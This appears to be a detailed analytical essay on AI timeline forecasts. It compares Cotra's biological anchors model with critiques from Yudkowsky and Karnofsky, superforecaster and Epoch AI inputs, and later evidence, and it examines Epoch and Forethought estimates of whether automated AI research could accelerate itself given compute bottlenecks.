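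Cotra had tried to allow for such problems by using several anchors and wide ranges. Yudkowsky replied that repeating a mistaken calculation in several ways does not correct it. He also criticised her assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. He said this implied that researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 they did not know how to train networks with many layers, and more computing power would not have helped. I think this is one of his better arguments. A steady rate of improvement can describe how the compute needed for an existing capability falls, but it is little help in predicting when a new capability will become possible.

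Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive earlier than Cotra did because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the methods that need the least computation. As an illustration, he compared the perhaps 10⁴³ operations evolution needed to produce human intelligence with the far smaller number needed to run a single brain. By his account, gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by making many small corrections, had already moved the computation needed for AGI about ten orders of magnitude from the first figure towards the second. He expected further discoveries to reduce it more, though he admitted that the illustration was mainly a way to persuade people who insisted on using biology.

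Yudkowsky refused to give a median year but acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Yudkowsky's essay includes a strong objection to his own position. The OpenPhil character argues that if Cotra's calculation is uninformative about AGI, Yudkowsky cannot also know that its estimate is too late. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, replying that the calculation is nearly uninformative and that, separately, his own model of AI happens to give earlier dates. His case for an earlier arrival therefore depends on views about AI research that he mostly does not defend in the essay.

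### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He called Cotra's method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines.

Karnofsky's main argument was that Yudkowsky had misread the method's purpose. Cotra had estimated when transformative AI could arrive by one route that needs a great deal of computation. Karnofsky argued that a route needing less would only bring it sooner, so the possibility of new methods did not make her estimate irrelevant. He quoted passages in which Cotra had made the same point. She thought her model probably overstated the chances of transformative AI for years as early as 2025, when other obstacles might remain, and understated them for years as late as 2075, when someone would probably have found another route.

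Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. A method that needs a lot of computation sets an upper bound on the amount required only if it works, and he doubted that this one would. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to GPT-3's design, with decades of further innovation, probably could produce transformative AI. The whole dispute depended on this disagreement, but both men wrote mostly about other matters.

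Karnofsky said he would take a comparison in watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. He thought AI's abilities were related to computation in this way. I think this answers the 20-watt example well, because it gives a reason to treat power and computation differently.

Karnofsky also thought the data poorly fitted "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always place strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's report had done. He noted that he expected transformative AI in about 40 years, while others who had read the report expected it in under 15. He did not think the earlier forecasts were bad. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast was much closer than the usual view that it was nowhere in sight. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that Moravec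 moved his date to 2040 in 1999, and that around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s.

Some readers thought that Karnofsky had missed the point. One argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that someone has to show why the computation evolution used is evidence of how much researchers will need. Karnofsky answered that this difference does not refute his guess that people will need no more computation than evolution did. He noted that Cotra's model gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century even on the extreme assumption that people will need as much as evolution did.

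Karnofsky did not claim to refute Yudkowsky's dates. He said the report gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. His only objections to their view were that the positive arguments for short timelines seemed weak to him and that he thought the burden of proof was on them.

### Where the exchange stands

Five years later, Karnofsky looks closer to being right about the method and Yudkowsky about the date. AI systems have improved far beyond GPT-4 and are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. This weakens Yudkowsky's main reason for rejecting the upper bound, though it is not a clean test, because his prediction concerned GPT-3's exact design and developers have since added other kinds of training. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's assumptions had mostly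 held up better than those of her critics. He also thought her date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and put most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Karnofsky's defence also shows a weakness in how Open Philanthropy used the report. If Cotra's calculation gives an upper bound, the median forecast should be earlier than its result. Cotra instead treated the result as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky preferred an even later date. He explained that both tended to push their forecasts later because people who predict dramatic events bear the burden of proof. Yudkowsky was right that this caution had no basis in biology. Cotra's 2022 revision, which assumed that a less capable system would be enough, supports his claim that the calculation left out routes that need less computation.

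### Applying the five tests

| Test | Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) | Yudkowsky's essay (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| The funder had published a figure | Yes | Yes |
| The grantee had the funder's money | Yes | Yes |
| Both forecast the same quantity | Mostly | Partly |
| The gap exceeds the funder's stated uncertainty | No | No |
| The organisation holds the view | No | Unclear |

Epoch's definition of transformative AI matches Cotra's fairly closely, and both models estimate when someone can afford to train it. But Epoch's median of 2036 is well within her range, because the aggressive case in her 2020 report gave a 45% chance by that year. Epoch had also said the result was not a forecast. According to AI Futures Project, Epoch's later model of AI and the economy, GATE, set the compute requirement the same way Cotra's did, so Epoch had not permanently abandoned her approach. The two sides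 were also in contact, since Barnett and Besiroglu thanked Davidson for comments on the paper.

MIRI was partway through a two-year Open Philanthropy grant when Yudkowsky published his essay. His forecast fails the fourth test because he named no year and "well before 2050" fits inside Cotra's range. Even odds on 2030 would have been much further from her 8%, but he does not seem to have meant them as a considered forecast. He contradicted the funder far more directly on whether its method deserved any weight. I think this disagreement matters more, given how heavily Karnofsky relied on the method, but the tests don't cover it because they compare forecasts.

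Yudkowsky's essay does not commit MIRI to his view, but a co-founder's opinion is much better evidence of MIRI's outlook than one researcher's essay would be of Epoch's. He repeatedly mocked the report as "Very Serious" and told its defenders to throw the whole model away. Karnofsky called this a misleading picture of how Open Philanthropy had presented an informal draft, and answered the arguments in public.

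## Disputes over spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress

Besides the compute requirement, Cotra's model depends on forecasts of spending on training runs, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress. In 2022 FRI collected forecasts on all three from superforecasters. Using these forecasts in Cotra's model moved its median date from 2050 to about 2090. Epoch's data, by contrast, indicated faster growth than Cotra had assumed.

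### Forecasts from the tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI reports that 169 forecasters took part, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war, or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and worked in teams, and each team explained its members' forecasts in writing. FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasoning, according to Hadshar in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The accuracy of a forecast for 2100 can't be checked until then, so on long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

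Three of the questions were similar to inputs in Cotra's model. They covered the compute cost of the largest AI experiment, the future price of computing power on a widely used processor, and how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Too few AI experts answered for a separate analysis, so Hadshar mainly compares Cotra with the superforecasters.

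| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in her 2020 report, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in her 2022 revision (both for 2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
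| Years for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.4 |

The tournament had no question on how much compute transformative AI would need, so FRI kept Cotra's distribution for that, and kept her other inputs wherever it had no forecast.

### Why the inputs differ

The widest disagreement was over spending. Many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of the largest training runs at the time. They argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of training text would keep language models small. Some suspected that companies had been spending for status and would soon stop.

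Cotra instead asked what a company could afford if it had a strong reason to spend. The biggest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought they could probably borrow up to half of that value. She reasoned that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars building a transformative model, including about $100 billion on the final training run. She based her long-run ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

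Cotra's starting figure of $1 billion for a training run by 2025 was weaker. It was consistent with a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Later work with more data put the doubling time at about six months, and Epoch AI found evidence that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. In 2022 Cotra said a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard.

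The two sides may also have been thinking of different training runs. Cotra forecast the cost of the largest run, published or secret. She guessed that secret runs were two to eight times as expensive as the largest published one. FRI's question also covered unreleased models, but the superforecasters did not mention them. Multiplying their $35 million by eight gives $280 million, close to the $300 million in Cotra's conservative case.

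The superforecasters forecast retail chip prices, while Cotra's 2022 figure allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap between their forecasts, though the gap is more than fivefold. In the longer term, Cotra expected chips to become more specialised for AI and new technologies such as optical computing to take over. The superforecasters discussed the same technologies but gave more weight to physical limits, scarce materials and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts, and called her price forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

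Algorithmic progress was the only input on which the superforecasters expected faster change than Cotra did. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can tune their methods directly for an image-recognition test but have no transformative model to tune them for. The superforecasters were forecasting the image test itself, so they had no reason to make the same adjustment. Cotra said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

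### How the date moved from 2050 to 2090

The superforecasters' starting training run is much smaller than Cotra's. Her $1 billion at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while their $35 million at 7 × 10¹⁷ buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 150 times less. But her model's 46% chance by 2050 comes from the 2020 report, which used an older, lower figure for FLOP per dollar. Compared with the 2020 inputs, the superforecasters' starting run is only about 16 times smaller.

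Their growth rates are also closer to Cotra's than the table suggests. Something that doubles every 2.5 years gains 0.4 doublings a year, and the doublings from each source add up:

| Doublings per year | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Total | 1.09 to 1.30 | 0.99 |

Effective compute therefore grows 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year with Cotra's inputs and about twofold with the superforecasters'. If these rates continued, the superforecasters' dates would be only slightly later than Cotra's. In the earlier example, Cotra's trends met a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2050, and the superforecasters' would meet it in about 2054.

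Cotra's report limits how far algorithmic progress can go, and that limit turns four years into several decades. She assumed that by 2100 better methods could cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She reasoned that if transformative AI already needs relatively little compute, researchers have less waste left to remove.

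A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is close to the medium-horizon anchor, so the thousandfold limit applies and the requirement can never fall below 10³² FLOP. With the superforecasters' fast algorithmic progress, it reaches that limit in about 2036. After that, only higher spending and cheaper chips help, and together they increase the size of the largest run by less than 30% a year. The largest run must grow to about four million times its 2024 size, which takes until about 2085. The limit matters much less with Cotra's inputs, delaying the date only from about 2045 to about 2050. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement for this anchor every two years and reaches the limit in about 2040, and spending and cheaper chips close the remaining gap by about 2050.

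This calculation uses a single requirement instead of Cotra's full distribution, but one of FRI's checks supports it. Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to about 2.7 years to allow for the narrow image test, and the model's results barely changed. This would be expected if algorithmic progress reaches its limit long before the end date at either speed.

Cotra's limit on spending, by contrast, narrows the gap between the two forecasts, because it restrains only her own, much faster spending growth. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest training run costs about $300 million in 2050 and never comes near the ceiling of 1% of GDP. Cotra's third limit, on how far chip prices can fall, does not affect either calculation before 2070.

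The delay also depends on transformative AI requiring a lot of compute. If it needed only 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, it would become affordable in about 2028 under her inputs and about 2031 under the superforecasters' inputs. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines if the requirement is low.

Running the full model with the different inputs gave these probabilities that transformative AI would be affordable:

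| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Fastest end of their ranges | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Slowest end of their ranges | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar's other post on the tournament gives the median as about 2080. The later date fits the published probabilities better. The model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and linear interpolation puts 50% at 2088.

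The superforecasters' inputs gave a median of 2090, 40 years later than the funder's. Cotra's conservative case had the same median, with a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Open Philanthropy had therefore already published this result as plausible, so the gap is within the funder's stated uncertainty and fails the test for a contradiction.

### What the forecasters themselves expected

Few if any of the people involved would have given 2090 as their own forecast. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 before the tournament ended. FRI presented 2090 as the date her model gives with different inputs, and thought the superforecasters would probably reject the model's assumptions. The superforecasters thought transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

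FRI surveyed the participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the model produced 35% from the superforecasters' inputs. The survey's definition of transformative AI, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, was less demanding than Cotra's, which implies growth of around 30% a year.

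They were less sceptical about AI itself than about its effect on growth. In the same survey, they gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has comparable economic effects. In the tournament, the median date for what FRI called advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. That milestone only required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as an AI, and to do well on three other tests, such as interview-level programming problems.

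The survey answers are too inconsistent to rely on heavily. Superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.75% chance of happening by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The experts made the same error by a wider margin, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey had no rewards for accuracy and no team discussion, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

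Most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Cotra lay outside the three inputs that FRI could compare. Replacing her figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with theirs lowered the 2070 probability to 35%. The remaining gap between 35% and 3.8% must come from doubts about her compute requirement, about whether compute is the main obstacle, or about whether AI would speed up economic growth that much. FRI's comparison could not test any of these.

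### Epoch's faster trends

Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch's Direct Approach model, with feedback from Epoch's staff. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's default inputs, 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% with the defaults to 49% with the experts' inputs and 38% with the superforecasters'.

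Spending caused the biggest difference here too. Epoch expected the cost of the largest run to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Algorithmic progress was a close second. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than the funder did but more slowly than Epoch did.

Epoch AI's model, like Cotra's, assumes that algorithmic progress eventually runs out. But Epoch AI draws the limit from a range of values, while Cotra fixed one for each anchor. Epoch AI also allows progress towards transformative models to be faster or slower than progress in image recognition, whereas Cotra allowed only for slower progress.

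The superforecasters' inputs imply that the largest training run in 2050 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Cotra's 2020 inputs imply about 10³², and Epoch AI projected about 2 × 10³⁵. Epoch's 2050 figure would meet the median requirements of three of Cotra's six anchors without any algorithmic progress. Epoch's central projection for 2030 exceeds what the superforecasters' inputs imply for 2050.

On this measure, Open Philanthropy's forecast lies almost midway between those of its two grantees, FRI and Epoch. Epoch's range for 2050 runs from about 10³² to 10³⁹ FLOP. Cotra's figure for Open Philanthropy is just inside the bottom of that range, and the figure from FRI's superforecasters is far below it.

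### Measurements since 2022

By 2023 Epoch had estimated all three trends. Its figure for the best chips was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, already above Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 and six times the superforecasters' forecast for 2024. Cotra's original figure in the funder's 2020 report was worse than the superforecasters', but the revised forecast she made two months before the tournament closed was better.

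Epoch estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost about $60 million. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million for the end of 2024, so it was already too low more than a year before the deadline, even though they made it long after Cotra made hers. Hadshar called this striking. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about 17 times Epoch's estimate, so in 2023 it was unclear which forecast would end up closer. Epoch also found that algorithmic progress had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months, roughly twice as fast as the superforecasters expected and three to five times as fast as Cotra expected.

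Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective used a longer record, John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for later years. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending growth and FLOP per dollar. They had not allowed for longer training runs, which added some growth. Their big mistake was on algorithmic progress. They had expected AI training to become 30% more efficient each year, but it became about three times as efficient. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030.

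Astral Codex Ten blames Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress on her reliance on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. Efficiency at the frontier was improving much faster. Cotra had adjusted for the difference between AlexNet and a transformative model, but in the wrong direction. Epoch's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that progress would be faster than her model assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised the model for using single values for such uncertain inputs, which made it overconfident.

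Astral Codex Ten adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's. In her model, this would also have required raising the limits on how far algorithmic progress can reduce the compute requirement. With a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and a thousandfold limit, faster progress only lowers the requirement to 10³² FLOP sooner, and her trends in spending and chip prices do not make that much computation affordable until about 2050.

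Threefold annual progress since 2020 would have reached Cotra's thousandfold limit by 2026. Further gains at that rate would be strong evidence that the limit was too low. They would not be proof, because Epoch's data measure how much less compute is needed to match performance that AI has already reached, while Cotra's limit applies to a system that nobody has trained.

These measurements support the superforecasters over Cotra only on algorithmic progress, which they expected to be faster than she did, though still slower than it was. Their spending forecasts, which did most to delay their dates, were much further from the evidence than hers. If their inputs had been right, the funder would have been basing grants on dates that were much too early, but Epoch's data imply that the funder's 2020 dates were too late.

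### The forecasters' record by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them covered AI performance on difficult tests. Large language models beat expectations on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from AI experts. The relative gap was widest for the Olympiad result, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

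Four outcomes that all depend on the same wave of progress are a small sample, and some events that forecasters consider unlikely should happen. Still, both groups erred in the same direction on all four, as the superforecasters did on spending. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both overestimated progress in producing green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

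Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat that rule. This is some evidence for Cotra's and Epoch's approach of extrapolating spending and chip prices, and against the superforecasters' expectation that spending growth would slow sharply. The evidence is limited because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and a simple rule does well on both.

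The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. Errors about 2024 and 2025 are therefore little help in deciding whose estimates for 2100 to trust. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%.

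## Disputes over whether automated AI research speeds itself up

Davidson's takeoff model contains a feedback loop in which AI systems that do more of the research help produce their successors sooner. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, its staff coded the model and ran the simulations for his Open Philanthropy report. The main simulation drew 10,000 sets of input values. Other simulations tried a more aggressive range for the compute that full automation needs, or tested which inputs mattered most. Epoch also published a mathematical description of the model and a website where visitors could change the inputs.

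Within about a year, researchers at Epoch were publishing doubts about how strong this feedback loop is. Their doubts mostly concern the case where AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays the same, which is narrower than Davidson's full model. Davidson called this case a software singularity, and others call it a software intelligence explosion.

### When research speeds itself up

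Epoch used a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

*growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the level of software, measured, for example, by how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. *E* is the research effort going into improving it, and θ is a constant. λ and β describe different kinds of diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves the growth rate from the same research effort, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

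While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, *E* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Epoch writes this as *E = cA*, where *c* is the stock of compute. Substituting it into the formula gives:

*growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)*

The growth rate of software rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r = λ/β* is the returns to software R&D. In the long run, *r* is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Doubling software also doubles the AI workforce, so progress accelerates only if that larger workforce produces more than one further doubling of software.

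Small differences in *r* greatly change the predicted pace of progress. Suppose β is 1 and software initially takes six months to double. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes nearly 21 months.

### Epoch's estimates of the returns

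*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating *r*. The simplest divides the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which works only if both are growing at a steady rate. The other three fit the formula to data statistically, and the best choice depends on how much data there is.

Epoch had plenty of data for only one kind of software, computer chess. Volunteers and other developers have frequently updated Stockfish, an open-source chess program, since 2013, and the project measures how much each update improves its play. Epoch converted these gains into the computing time they save, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. Progress was uneven and jumped in 2020, when developers added neural networks, so Erdil and colleagues used statistical models that allow for sudden jumps.

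For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average growth rate over several years. It started from a wide range of possible values for *r* and narrowed the range using that single figure and the number of authors publishing relevant papers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the results, along with an estimate for the whole US economy:

| Domain | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* |
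|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83, standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | Median above 1 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | Median above 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | Median above 1 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Authors of papers | Median above 1 |
| US economy | Economy-wide research | About 0.25 |

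None of the estimates of returns to software research differs significantly from 1 in the statistical sense, and the chess estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1. Epoch gave chess the most weight because its data were the best, but still thought it very plausible that the returns exceed 1.

Even if the chess figure is accurate, it may not apply to automated AI research, because it measures research effort by the number of tests, which use computing power. An AI workforce that could write many more proposals but had no more computing power to test them might achieve less than the figure implies. The computer vision and reinforcement learning figures measure how efficiently systems train or learn from examples, but the formula requires a measure of how efficiently they run.

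Erdil and colleagues also reported that many measures of research effort fail a basic test, since they predict progress no better than assuming that effort has no effect. Measures can also be too narrow or too broad. Counting only people who work on leading chess programs gives much faster growth in effort, and so a lower *r*, than counting everyone who works on game-playing programs.

These estimates do not contradict Davidson's model. They leave open whether software alone could sustain the acceleration, and Epoch AI concluded that the data did not provide strong evidence that it could. But Davidson's model also includes growth in chips and research spending, which can keep research effort rising even if *r* for software is below 1. His three-year takeoff therefore does not require a software-only singularity. Epoch thought its results made accelerating growth more likely if AI automated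 research and the supply of compute also grew, which is close to what Davidson had modelled.

### Why compute might stop the loop

The formula above assumes that progress depends only on thinking. AI researchers also need compute to run experiments, and Epoch warned that better software might not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. It noted that hardware and software had historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu later tried to measure this compute bottleneck, which they said Epoch researchers had raised informally.

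Economists describe how well two inputs replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. If research labour *L* and compute for experiments *K* have equal weights, research effort is:

*E = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

If labour and compute are both set to 1 today, research effort is also 1. The parameter ρ determines how much extra labour raises research effort when compute stays fixed. At ρ = 1, labour and compute are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either limits what more of the other can add, much as extra cooks can't produce many more meals in a kitchen with one oven.

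Take ρ = −0.4 and let the number of AI researchers grow without limit while compute stays fixed. *L^ρ* then shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^(1/ρ), or 0.5^(−2.5). This is about 5.7. If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort, even an infinite number of researchers could make it only 5.7 times faster. The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero:

| ρ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | From a million times the labour | Maximum |
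|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Any ceiling on research effort eventually stops the loop. Once effort can't rise further, progress slows from its new peak because improvements keep getting harder to find. An *r* above 1 matters only if the inputs can replace each other well enough for research effort to keep growing.

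The ceiling may still allow a large speedup. At ρ = −0.4, AI systems could make a year's progress in about nine weeks, and at ρ = −0.2 in less than two weeks. An Epoch researcher who believed in the bottleneck could therefore reject a runaway loop and still expect research to become several times faster.

### Davidson's reply from outside the funder

Davidson had left Open Philanthropy for Forethought by the time this dispute peaked in 2025, and he was defending his own view, not the funder's. Since he no longer worked for the organisation that funded Epoch, disagreeing with him was a weaker test of its researchers' independence than publishing the 2024 estimates had been, though his 2023 report remained Open Philanthropy's work.

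He offered several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero than −0.4. The main estimate he discussed came from a 2014 study of how easily manufacturing plants swap workers for machines. AI research may be quite different, because better researchers can design experiments more carefully and choose which ones to run, so that they learn more from the same compute.

A reader gave Davidson a further argument from the history of AI research. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by several orders of magnitude, and if ρ were strongly negative, the scarcer input should have become a severe bottleneck. Davidson found this compelling and concluded that ρ should be above −0.2 in the simple formula. But he thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such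 experiments a company can run has changed much less.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, also argued that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, neither input limits the other. This reply depends on the size of the experiments. If researchers need experiments as large as the latest training run, and companies use their better algorithms to train more powerful models, the growing demands of each experiment cancel out the efficiency gains.

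Eth and Davidson also judged the returns to software research differently from Epoch. They gave most weight to language models, which they thought were the most likely basis for an AI that automates research. They combined Epoch's estimate of training efficiency with a separate estimate of falling running costs and concluded that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. That is probably faster than research effort has grown, which implies an *r* above 1. Epoch had relied on chess because it had the best data. Both choices are defensible, but Epoch's puts *r* below 1.

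Forethought also considered how long it takes to train a new model, which can be months. If every generation needed a training run that long, progress could not keep accelerating at the same rate. Eth and Davidson replied that more efficient algorithms would shorten training runs too. Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates a case in which compute for experiments stays constant while cognitive labour rises in proportion to the level of software. The simulation therefore accounts for the limited compute that Epoch had emphasised.

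### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes, but if they keep the ratio roughly the same, each probably depends on the other.

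Their estimate depended on how they counted compute. Using total research compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that extra labour can keep raising research effort without a ceiling. When they instead counted the number of experiments that compute could support at the size of the largest training runs, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is within the margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

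They preferred the version with large experiments and said it made them somewhat more worried about a bottleneck, but their views changed little. They had data on only four companies, and only a few years of it for some. They also had to assume that all four had always divided compute between research and final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024. If that ratio changed, the result with large experiments could be badly wrong.

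Epoch published another argument for the bottleneck in its newsletter. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reported his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also tend to need the most compute to find and test. Josephson was a guest author, so his article shows only that Epoch was willing to publish it.

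Later in 2025, Epoch's Anson Ho and Whitfill wrote that the whole debate, including Epoch's own estimates, rested on flawed data and models. They still produced new estimates of *r*, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only the 90% range for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1.

They then allowed for compute, which they estimated makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, extra labour would count for only a third as much, and the central estimates would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would still be faster than today but would not keep accelerating.

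Ho and Whitfill doubted the formula, so they did not treat this as a refutation. Jones designed it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, but automated research could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The formula doesn't limit how many researchers can work in parallel, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also counts AI researchers without accounting for how capable they are, although unlimited copies of a weak model like GPT-2 would achieve little. Ho and Whitfill's measures of research effort also left out ideas borrowed from other fields, which probably made *r* look too low.

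They instead proposed experiments in which companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and compare the teams' progress. They also suggested testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much apparent software progress comes from better data. But they admitted that checking results at the largest scale would need as much compute as the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

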